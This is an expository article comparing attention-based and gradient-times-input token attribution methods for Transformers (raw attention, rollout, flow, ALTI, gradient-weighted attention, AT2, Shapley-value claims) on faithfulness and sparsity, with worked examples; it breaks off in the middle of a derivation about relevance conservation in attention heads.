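# Gradient-times-input and attention-based explanations of Transformers: faithfulness and sparsity compared

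## Token importance scores, and what faithful and sparse mean

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive or negative. Suppose it labels the four-word film review "Slow but deeply moving" as positive. To explain that label, researchers usually compute token importance scores, which estimate how much each word, or piece of a word, contributed to it.

Most classifiers of this kind are Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT (a text-reading model that Google released in 2018) and today's large language models. Two obvious sources of importance scores in a Transformer are its attention weights, which it already computes to combine information from different words, and its gradient, which measures how an output responds to a small change in an input. Scores from the two sources can rank the words of the same sentence quite differently.

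### What a Transformer computes

The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. The result is the token's vector, which a stack of layers then updates.

Attention heads are the parts that let one token's vector affect another's. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write the computation compactly. Each head has learned matrices that turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token j, the head takes the dot product of j's query with the key of each token i and divides by a constant, which gives a matching score qᵢⱼ. The softmax function then turns the matching scores into attention weights:

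pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for token j sum to one. The head's output for j is the weighted average of all the value vectors. For example, when the network updates "moving", a head might put 0.6 of its weight on "deeply", 0.3 on "moving", and split the remaining 0.1 between "slow" and "but".

That is one row of one head's attention matrix. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a four-token review produces 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 attention weights. The actual count is higher because BERT adds marker tokens at both ends. Any attention-based explanation must reduce these weights to four scores, one per token, and the methods differ in how they do it.

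A residual connection adds each layer's result to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it, so the token's own content remains even where the attention heads give it little weight. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. This divisor depends on the input, which causes problems for gradients.

At the top of the model, a linear readout turns the final vector into logits, one raw number per possible answer. A sentiment classifier has a logit for "positive" and another for "negative", while a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes current models this way, with a last layer normalization before the readout. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding has one entry for each number in the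 embedding, which gives the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed slightly.

### Scores with a sign and scores without one

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input token, for how much each token contributed to a given output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of the methods, defines it as a vector of signed contributions. Gradient times input fits that definition because it takes the dot product of each token's embedding with the gradient at that embedding, which can be negative. For the film review, it might give −1.0 for "slow", +0.2 for "but", +0.8 for "deeply" and +2.0 for "moving" (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is sensible). In this example, "slow" lowered the positive logit and the other words raised it.

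Attention weights cannot show whether a token helped or hurt the prediction, because the softmax never produces a negative number. A large weight on "slow" looks the same in either case. Sarpong and Commey describe attention as "at best a partial" attribution because the weights show which tokens the model attends to but not why those tokens matter for the answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, count the missing sign heavily against attention. They argue that a good explanation must get the direction of a token's effect right as well as its size. Their test replaces the token with the largest absolute score and checks whether the model's confidence moves the way the sign implies. Methods whose scores all have the same sign, including raw attention, did worst. People read a direction into unsigned scores,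 though arguably they shouldn't, because a brightly highlighted word looks like a reason for the answer.

Both gradient-based and attention-based scores can be signed or unsigned. Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, can give signed scores, and some gradient methods discard the sign by taking absolute values. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask every study to state whether its scores are signed, absolute or normalized.

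The phrase "a given output" also needs care when the model generates text. A classifier has a single output to explain, but a language model produces one token at a time, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that a score has no fixed meaning here until the analyst states which output it explains, what stays fixed and which tokens may receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", but if only the prompt may receive credit, most of it goes to "black". On 120 questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Anyone who took those scores to show how the prompt shaped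 the answer would badly underestimate the prompt's influence.

### Faithful and plausible

An attribution can look right and still be wrong about the model. Suppose the classifier has learned from thousands of short reviews that "but" nearly always comes before praise, and that it relies on this pattern and hardly uses "moving". Readers would be satisfied with an attribution that put most of its weight on "moving", even though the correct one would put it on "but" and puzzle them.

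In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no reason to doubt it, which may be the worst case.

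They rule out human judgement in tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. For the same reason, they rule out testing against answers that human annotators have marked as correct. Annotators mark what a model ought to use, but an explanation should also work for the model's mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that explanations can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model made its predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats usefulness as separate from both faithfulness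 and plausibility.

### Why faithfulness has no single measure

If people cannot judge faithfulness, researchers need another way to test it, but they have no list of true contributions to check the scores against. They have instead measured faithfulness in what Sarpong and Commey call "several inequivalent ways". Some remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how the prediction changes. Others check whether the scores add up to the output, or retrain the model without the highest-scoring features and measure how much accuracy drops.

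Scores can be tested on whether they predict the effect of removing each input and on whether they add up to the output, and these tests can conflict even when there is no error. Sarpong and Commey use a toy model that multiplies two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with both inputs set to 1, so the output is 1. A rough equivalent in language is a model that responds to "not bad" only when both words are present. Setting either input to 0 removes it and drops the output to 0, so the scores must be (1, 1) to predict the effect of each removal. Those scores add up to 2, twice the output, so no list passes both tests. The list (½, ½) adds up correctly but understates the effect of each removal by half.

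Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the assumptions they found behind these tests into three groups. The first is that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs that get similar outputs. The third, which tests that delete words rely on, is that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. That assumption is false for the multiplying model, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, though much of the literature depends on it.

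The differences between these measures matter because the measures can disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey report work by Tomsett and colleagues in which a method that came first on one measure often came last on another. Sun (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

The word "faithful" can still be useful if it describes a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. On that view, a claim that one method is more faithful than another should state the test and the model used. A method that wins under several tests with different assumptions has a much better case than one that wins under a single test.

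### Sparsity as an effective number of tokens

Readers also want an explanation to be short. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, start from the observation that people cannot process much information at once, and propose a measure of how far an attribution spreads. Divide the absolute value of each score by the total of the absolute values. This gives shares pᵢ that sum to one. Then compute their entropy:

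H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Bhatt and colleagues compute entropy with the natural logarithm and call it complexity. With base 2, entropy is measured in bits. An attribution with low entropy is sparse, meaning that a few tokens hold most of the score.

Bits are hard to picture, but 2 to the power H is easier, because it behaves like a count of tokens. If k tokens share the score equally and the rest get nothing, H equals log₂ k and 2^H is exactly k. Uneven lists give values in between. (Language modellers know the same quantity as perplexity.) Here are three lists of shares for the film review:

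| Shares | Slow | but | deeply | moving | H in bits | Effective number of tokens, 2^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Signed scores made absolute | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 3.2 |

In the peaked list, "moving" adds only 0.124 bits to the entropy, while each of the other words adds 0.152. Small scores can therefore raise the effective number quite a lot when added together, and a long text has many of them.

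The last row uses the absolute values of the gradient-times-input scores given earlier, which were −1.0, +0.2, +0.8 and +2.0. Dividing the signed scores by their sum would give "slow" a share of −0.5, and a negative number has no real logarithm. With absolute values, however, "slow" counts just like a word that supported the prediction. Dropping the negative score instead would give an effective number of 2.2 rather than 3.2, so a comparison of sparsity between attention and gradients depends on this choice.

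Averaging can also make attributions less sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two attributions over two features, [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Each has an entropy of zero, but their average, [−0.5, 0.5], has the highest entropy possible. For the same reason, the average of twelve attention heads can be flat even if every head is peaked.

Entropy also grows with sentence length, since the maximum for n tokens is log₂ n, so comparisons of entropy are only fair on the same sentences. For the sentences studied in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022), perfectly even scores would have an average entropy of 4.09 bits, or about 17 effective tokens.

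*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy may not match what people mean by complexity. It also describes an alternative by Nguyen and Martínez, which is the smallest number of features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. Computing that number requires the model, whereas entropy is computed from the scores alone and so doesn't show whether they are right. An attribution with all its weight on "but" has an effective number of one, whatever the classifier does. If the classifier uses all four words equally, the faithful attribution gives them equal weight.

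Only experiments can therefore show whether sparsity and faithfulness are linked. In tests by Brandl and colleagues, the less sparse scores tended to be less faithful. But their sparsest scores came from small networks trained from scratch for the task, so sparsity was not the only thing that varied. For Transformers, this leaves open whether scores from attention weights or from gradient times input are more faithful, and whether a sparse attribution is more likely to be faithful or just easier to read.

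## Importance scores computed from attention weights

Obtaining attention weights requires no extra computation, but it is hard to combine them across layers while tracking which input token the information came from.

### Raw attention

A classifier built on BERT computes its logits from the final vector of [CLS], the marker token at the start of the text. A token's raw attention score is usually the attention weight from [CLS] to that token in the last layer, averaged over heads. The last layer seems the natural choice because the classifier computes the logits from its output.

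By the last layer, however, the vector at a token's position no longer represents only that token. In "Slow but deeply moving", eleven earlier layers of BERT-base have mixed information from the other words into the vector at "moving". A weight of 0.4 on that position applies to the whole mixture and doesn't show how much of it came from "deeply". In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer Transformer and found that the marker's weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that by then all the positions may carry similar information.

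First-layer attention avoids this problem because each position still holds a single token's embedding, but it covers only the first of many updates. If "slow" changes the vector at "but" in layer 1, and that vector changes the one at the marker in layer 5, the marker's first-layer weights don't reflect this indirect effect.

Large language models have no classification marker, so the relevant weights are those for the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. The choice of layer also matters in these models because they tend to put a great deal of attention on the first token of a sequence, a tendency called the attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the sink helps the model avoid mixing its tokens' vectors too much. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around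 layer 2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026). Raw attention from later layers can therefore give its highest score to a token that has little to do with the answer.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both treat the network as a graph, with a node for each position in each layer and an edge for each attention weight, averaged over heads.

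They first correct for the residual connection, which carries a token's existing vector past the attention heads. If W is a layer's attention matrix and V its input, the layer's output is V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout then treats each edge weight as the proportion of information that passes along that edge. The weight of a path is the product of its edges, and a token's score is the sum over all paths from that token to the output position. Multiplying the matrices does this in one go:

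Rollout = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

Suppose a network has two layers and three tokens, and its classifier reads its answer from position 1. With the residual included, the rows of the layer 1 matrix are (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The layer 2 row for position 1 is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Token 1 can reach the output through any of the three positions in layer 1, so its rollout score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.51.

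Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities. A token's score is the most that can flow through the pipes between that token and the output position. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its weight is the smallest attention weight along it rather than the product of those weights. For token 1, the three paths can carry 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so its score is 0.9.

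| | Through position 1 | Through position 2 | Through position 3 | Score | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, token 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rollout, token 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Rollout, token 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Flow, token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Flow, token 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Flow, token 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

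Without the residual, the layer 2 row is (0, 0.6, 0.4), so last-layer raw attention gives token 1 a score of zero, while rollout and flow both rank it first.

With two layers, the paths from one token never share a pipe, so adding up their minimums is enough. In a deeper network the paths overlap, and the sum could exceed what the shared pipes can carry. Finding the true maximum takes a maximum-flow algorithm, which is slow. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a running time of order d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow, so doubling the length of the text makes rollout take about four times as long and flow about sixteen times. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed rollout at 0.154 seconds and flow at 2.301 seconds on one ten-word sentence. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) left flow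 out of their experiments for computational reasons.

### What the first tests found

Given the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model predicted with 96% accuracy whether the verb would be singular or plural. The task is useful for testing explanations because the subject ("key") should matter most, while "cabinets" is a distraction.

To get reference scores, they replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. This is a form of leave-one-out that they call blank-out. They also used the gradients of the input as a second reference. Then they compared rankings over 2,000 test sentences, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

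| Marker's scores at | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention and blank-out | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout and blank-out | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow and blank-out | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention and gradients | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout and gradients | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Flow and gradients | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow match blank-out far better than raw attention does, but raw attention at the first layer does about as well as either. The correlations are also sensitive to small changes. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual, which raises a single entry in the marker's row, yet the correlation with blank-out drops from 0.69 to 0.32.

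The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappeared on a more realistic model, a DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On a sample of only 100 sentences, last-layer correlations with the gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all close to zero.

Rollout has further problems with large language models. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed it for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*. Nearly all the score fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, and the pattern varied little between texts.

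At each layer, a path can go through the attention heads or along the residual connection, and rollout weights both options equally. A 12-layer model has 4,096 possible paths. About 85% of them pass through attention between four and eight times, and only 0.3% do so once or never. Liang and colleagues suspect that the model needs fewer rounds of mixing than it has layers, so the long paths mostly add up attention sinks. When they separated the paths by length, those with a single attention step had the weakest sinks. Using only these paths amounts to taking a plain average of the layers' attention matrices.

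They also trained an image classifier on attention maps from other language models to recognize which text a map came from. On maps from Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the correct text 27.9% of the time with rollout and 52.6% with the plain average. This accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness, but a map that hardly changes from text to text can't explain much about any one text.

Abnar and Zuidema had expected part of this problem. Their model let every token attend to every other, but they warned that both methods would be biased towards early tokens in a language model that generates text, where tokens attend only backwards. In such a model, the first token of a prompt can send its flow through every later position, while the last can send it only through its own. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rescales the flows to remove this effect of position,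 so that all tokens would get equal scores if all attention weights were equal. This corrects for the shape of the network but would not remove a sink, which is a real concentration of attention weight.

### What attention weights leave out

For a given input, rollout and flow produce the same scores whichever class the user asks about. For example, swapping the two logits of a sentiment classifier reverses every label but leaves the attention weights unchanged, so both methods explain "positive" and "negative" with the same scores. Chefer and colleagues make this criticism of rollout. Rollout's scores also have no sign, so two contributions that cancel out in the model can both get high scores.

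Scores computed from attention weights also leave out the value vectors. An attention weight only multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Rollout and flow both ignore the feed-forward network in each layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. This network moves no information between tokens, but it can amplify or erase what the attention heads added.

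Several later methods put some of this back.

**Norm-weighted attention** adds the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output for token i as a sum of vectors αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), one for each token j. Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f turns the vector xⱼ into what the head would add to the output at full weight:

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

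W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O maps it back to the model's full width. The score of token j is the length of its term in the sum:

score = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

In the film review, a head might put a weight of 0.6 on "deeply" and 0.3 on "moving". If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 2, the scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so "moving" now ranks above "deeply".

Such reversals occur in BERT. It often puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, and earlier researchers had noticed that changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. On 992 sequences from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector. Larger weights tended to come with shorter vectors, so little information from the separator got through. BERT also tended to give frequent words short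 vectors, although it did not give them smaller weights.

Language models show a similar pattern at the attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token receives heavy attention, but its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Raw attention should therefore greatly overstate this token's contribution, and norm weighting should correct much of the error.

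**ALTI** (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) also takes direction into account. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) object to rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection matter equally. Earlier measurements on BERT had found that attention had relatively little influence. ALTI measures the balance for each token instead of fixing it at one half.

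It uses a decomposition from later work by Kobayashi and colleagues, which covers the attention heads, the residual connection and layer normalization together. Apart from constant terms, the output yᵢ is a sum of vectors Tᵢ(xⱼ), one for each token j:

Tᵢ(xⱼ) = (1/σ) L [Σₕ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)], with xᵢ added inside the brackets when j = i

The sum runs over the heads h, each with its own α and f. L is the linear part of layer normalization, and σ is its divisor. ALTI then scores each vector by how close it lies to the output, measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences, written ‖·‖₁:

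cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens

Suppose the output is (3, 1), the sum of (4, 1) from one token and (−1, 0) from another. Their Euclidean lengths are about 4.1 and 1, so a norm-based score would give the second token a share of roughly 20%, although it reduces the output's first coordinate. ALTI takes the output's L1 norm, which is 4, and subtracts the L1 distance between each token's vector and the output, setting negative scores to zero. The first token's distance is 1, so it scores 3. The second token's distance is 5, so it scores zero.

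Finally, ALTI multiplies the matrices of these contributions across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. In removal tests in the paper that introduced it, ALTI was much more faithful than rollout. But it gives an opposing token zero where a signed method would give a negative score, and it skips the feed-forward networks. It also traces information only as far as the final vector, so it cannot give different scores for different classes.

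**Gradient-weighted attention** ties the scores to a chosen output. Chefer and colleagues (2021) compute two quantities for every attention weight. One is the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to that weight. The other is the weight's relevance R, which they get by a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping its total. For each layer they then compute

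Ā = I + meanₕ (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and meanₕ averages over the heads. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the final scores, as in rollout.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), extends the approach to models that combine text with images and to models with separate encoders and decoders. It drops the relevance step and uses the attention weights themselves:

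Ā = meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The product of an attention weight and its gradient estimates how much the output would fall if that weight went to zero. If attention to "slow" lowers the "positive" logit, the product is negative and the method discards it. The same weight can get a positive score when the chosen class is "negative". The explanation therefore depends on the chosen class, but it still shows only the evidence in favour of that class. Because the method uses gradients, it is no longer based on attention alone.

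All these methods combine the heads by a fixed rule, which may be a mistake when heads attend to very different things. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, for the shortest field goal in an account of an American football game. One head in layer 19 assigned high weights to the three field-goal distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 assigned high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

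Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a piece of text s is a weighted sum over layers l and heads h,

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

where a is the attention that the head pays to s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients θ come from training on 2,000 examples. For each one, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide random parts of the text 32 times and fit the coefficients to predict the effect on the answer. After those 64,000 runs of the model, a new explanation takes less time than a single further run. In their tests, AT2 matched methods that need dozens of runs for every new example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the heads did badly.

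AT2 works without tracing mixtures back through the layers, which suggests that the vector at each position stays more closely tied to its own token than rollout assumes. Its success also suggests that attention weights contain useful information about influence, although researchers had to measure influence directly to find out which weights to use.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Flow seemed for a time to have a theoretical advantage over the other attention scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set out to prove that attention flows are Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the payoff that a group S would earn by itself. A player's Shapley value is the amount that the player adds on joining the group, averaged over all the orders in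 which the n players could join:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

Shapley values always add up to the full payoff. A player who never adds anything gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get the same value. Each game has only one set of Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky regard such properties as conditions for a faithful explanation. They also argue that raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases.

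In their game, the players are tokens in a single layer, such as the input tokens. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole network, and a group's payoff is the part of that fixed flow that passes through its members. A token therefore adds its own outflow whenever it joins, whichever tokens are already in the group. The Shapley value is the average of a token's contributions over all joining orders, so it equals the token's outflow.

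But this argument works for any numbers. If we score each token by its number of letters and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores, the letter counts are the Shapley values of that game. Such a result is only interesting if the payoff is something that people want explained.

Another difficulty is that more than one flow can reach the maximum, as the three-token example shows. When all three tokens send flow at the same time, the network can carry only 1.0 in total, because the edges into the output position have capacities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Token 1 can contribute anything from 0.3 to 0.9 of that total, depending on how much the other two supply. Rollout's scores of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15 are one of the solutions, which casts doubt on the claim that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that the scores are not well-defined under the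 2021 definition. They solved the flow problem in two equivalent ways and got different scores for every sentence they tried.

Recomputing the flow for each group would remove the ambiguity, but then the proof fails. Metzger and colleagues point out that flows from tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity further along, even if the tokens aren't directly connected. In the example, token 2 can send 0.7 alone, but it adds only 0.1 once token 1 is in the group. Averaging each token's added flow over all six orders gives Shapley values of about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.12, which match neither the flow scores nor their normalized form.

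Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the table above, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. The scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 are then Shapley values, but of a game whose total payoff is 1.9, although the network can carry only 1.0. They call the correspondence trivial and defend the scores as useful in examples.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the joint flow but make it unique by adding a penalty that grows steeply as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or full capacity. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the proof again fixes the flow in advance, so we learn no more about the model from it than from the original proof. Their other change probably matters more. In one version, the capacities are attention weights multiplied by their gradients, with negative products set to zero. This makes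 the flow depend on the chosen output, and in their removal tests it usually did better than flow through plain attention weights.

Even a correct proof would not have shown that flow explains the model's answer, because the payoff is an amount of flow, not a logit or a probability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct, but they say that it reflects the model's confidence. It cannot reflect confidence when the flow runs to a single output position, because the weights into that position sum to one and the layers below can always supply that much, so the total is 1 for every text. A token whose value vectors are all zero could also have a large flow but no influence on the answer through attention to it.

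Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, start from the payoff instead. They accept that attention weights are not Shapley values and use them to build a game that should approximate the model's behaviour. For a chosen class, they multiply each attention weight by its gradient, drop the negative gradients and average over all layers and heads. The result is a matrix M, from which they define three payoffs for a group of tokens:

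- the sum of the entries in M that link the classification marker to the group's members;
- the sum of the entries that link the members to each other, in both directions;
- the same sum over pairs, but with only the larger of the two directions counted.

The first payoff is a plain sum, so the Shapley formula just returns the marker's entries in M, up to a scaling factor, as Eggen and colleagues note. The second also simplifies to a form that takes little computation. Only the third needs the full calculation over all possible groups, and for long texts they estimate it from 100 sampled groups.

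They compared the results with Shapley values whose payoff is the model's actual prediction, which they could compute exactly only for texts of up to 15 tokens. On these texts, removing the tokens that the exact values ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.301 on average. For the best of the three attention games, the drop was 0.209. That game was the plain sum, the only one of the three in which the Shapley calculation changes nothing. Without gradients, the same game produced a drop of only 0.132, so the improvement came from the gradients.

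## Gradient times input, and where it fails in a Transformer

In several of the methods above, most of the improvement came from multiplying attention weights by their gradients. Gradient times input drops the attention weights and uses only gradients. For token i, with embedding xᵢ and a chosen output f, the dot product is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The output f is usually a logit or the difference between two logits. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens, so the method takes little compute. Researchers still use it as a standard baseline, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

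### An estimate of what removal would do

Suppose we remove token i by replacing its embedding with zeros. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line through the current input, predicts the new output:

f(with xᵢ = 0) ≈ f(x) − xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The score R(xᵢ) is therefore an estimate of how far the output would fall without the token. A negative score predicts a rise.

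The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the current embedding down to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact effect of removal as the input times the average slope along that path. Gradient times input uses the slope at the starting point instead, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the output equals x up to a maximum of 1, and x is currently 2. Removing x would lower the output by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the score is also zero, a problem known as saturation.

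In a linear model the slope never changes, so the estimate is exact. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the scores are 105,000 and 10,000. They add up to the predicted capital, $115,000, so they conserve the output. (If the formula had a constant term, the scores would fall short by that amount.) The gradients alone are 1.05 and 10, which would rank the second investment first. That ranking is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but it doesn't show how much each investment contributed to the $115,000.

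The gradient norm, another common score, is the length of a token's gradient, so it has no sign and leaves out the embedding itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (often zero) to the input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

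### What the scores add up to

The sum of all the scores has a simple meaning. It is the rate at which the output changes when we scale every embedding by the same factor α:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = d/dα f(αx), at α = 1

If doubling the embeddings always doubles the output, this rate equals the output and the scores conserve it. Linear models behave this way, and so do some deep networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* for networks built from weight matrices and ReLU functions, which set negative numbers to zero, provided that the layers add no constants (bias terms). The proof also covers networks with residual connections. In all these networks, gradient times input gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, but needs one gradient calculation instead of the typical 20 to 300.

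Transformers contain operations that scale differently. When a network multiplies two inputs, doubling both makes the output four times as large, and the gradient-times-input scores add up to twice the output. For the multiplying toy model discussed earlier, the method therefore gives (1, 1). Each score correctly predicts the effect of removing its input, but the scores add up to 2 when the output is 1.

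### Relevance from layer to layer

To find where a Transformer stops conserving, Ali and colleagues rewrote gradient times input as a form of LRP. They apply the same formula inside the network, to the inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ of any component, and call the results relevance. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂yⱼ)

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ and writing ∂f/∂yⱼ as R(yⱼ)/yⱼ gives a rule for passing relevance backwards:

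R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ/yⱼ) R(yⱼ)

In a linear layer with weights wᵢⱼ, the factor in front of R(yⱼ) is wᵢⱼxᵢ/yⱼ, the share of yⱼ that came from xᵢ. The shares add up to one, so no relevance is lost or created. If every component worked like this, the token scores would add up to the output. Ali and colleagues found that two components, the attention head and layer normalization, fail badly to conserve relevance.

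Other departures are smaller. Bias terms absorb some relevance, and activation functions other than ReLU need not scale with their input. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also lists the multiplicative gates in the feed-forward networks of many newer language models, which double relevance for the same reason as in the toy model.

### Attention heads

Leaving aside the value matrix, an attention head's output for position j is yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ. With fixed attention weights pᵢⱼ this would be a linear layer. But the weights also depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues write xᵢ for a token that supplies a key and x′ⱼ for one that supplies a query, although in practice these are usually the same tokens. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

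Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(qⱼ, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

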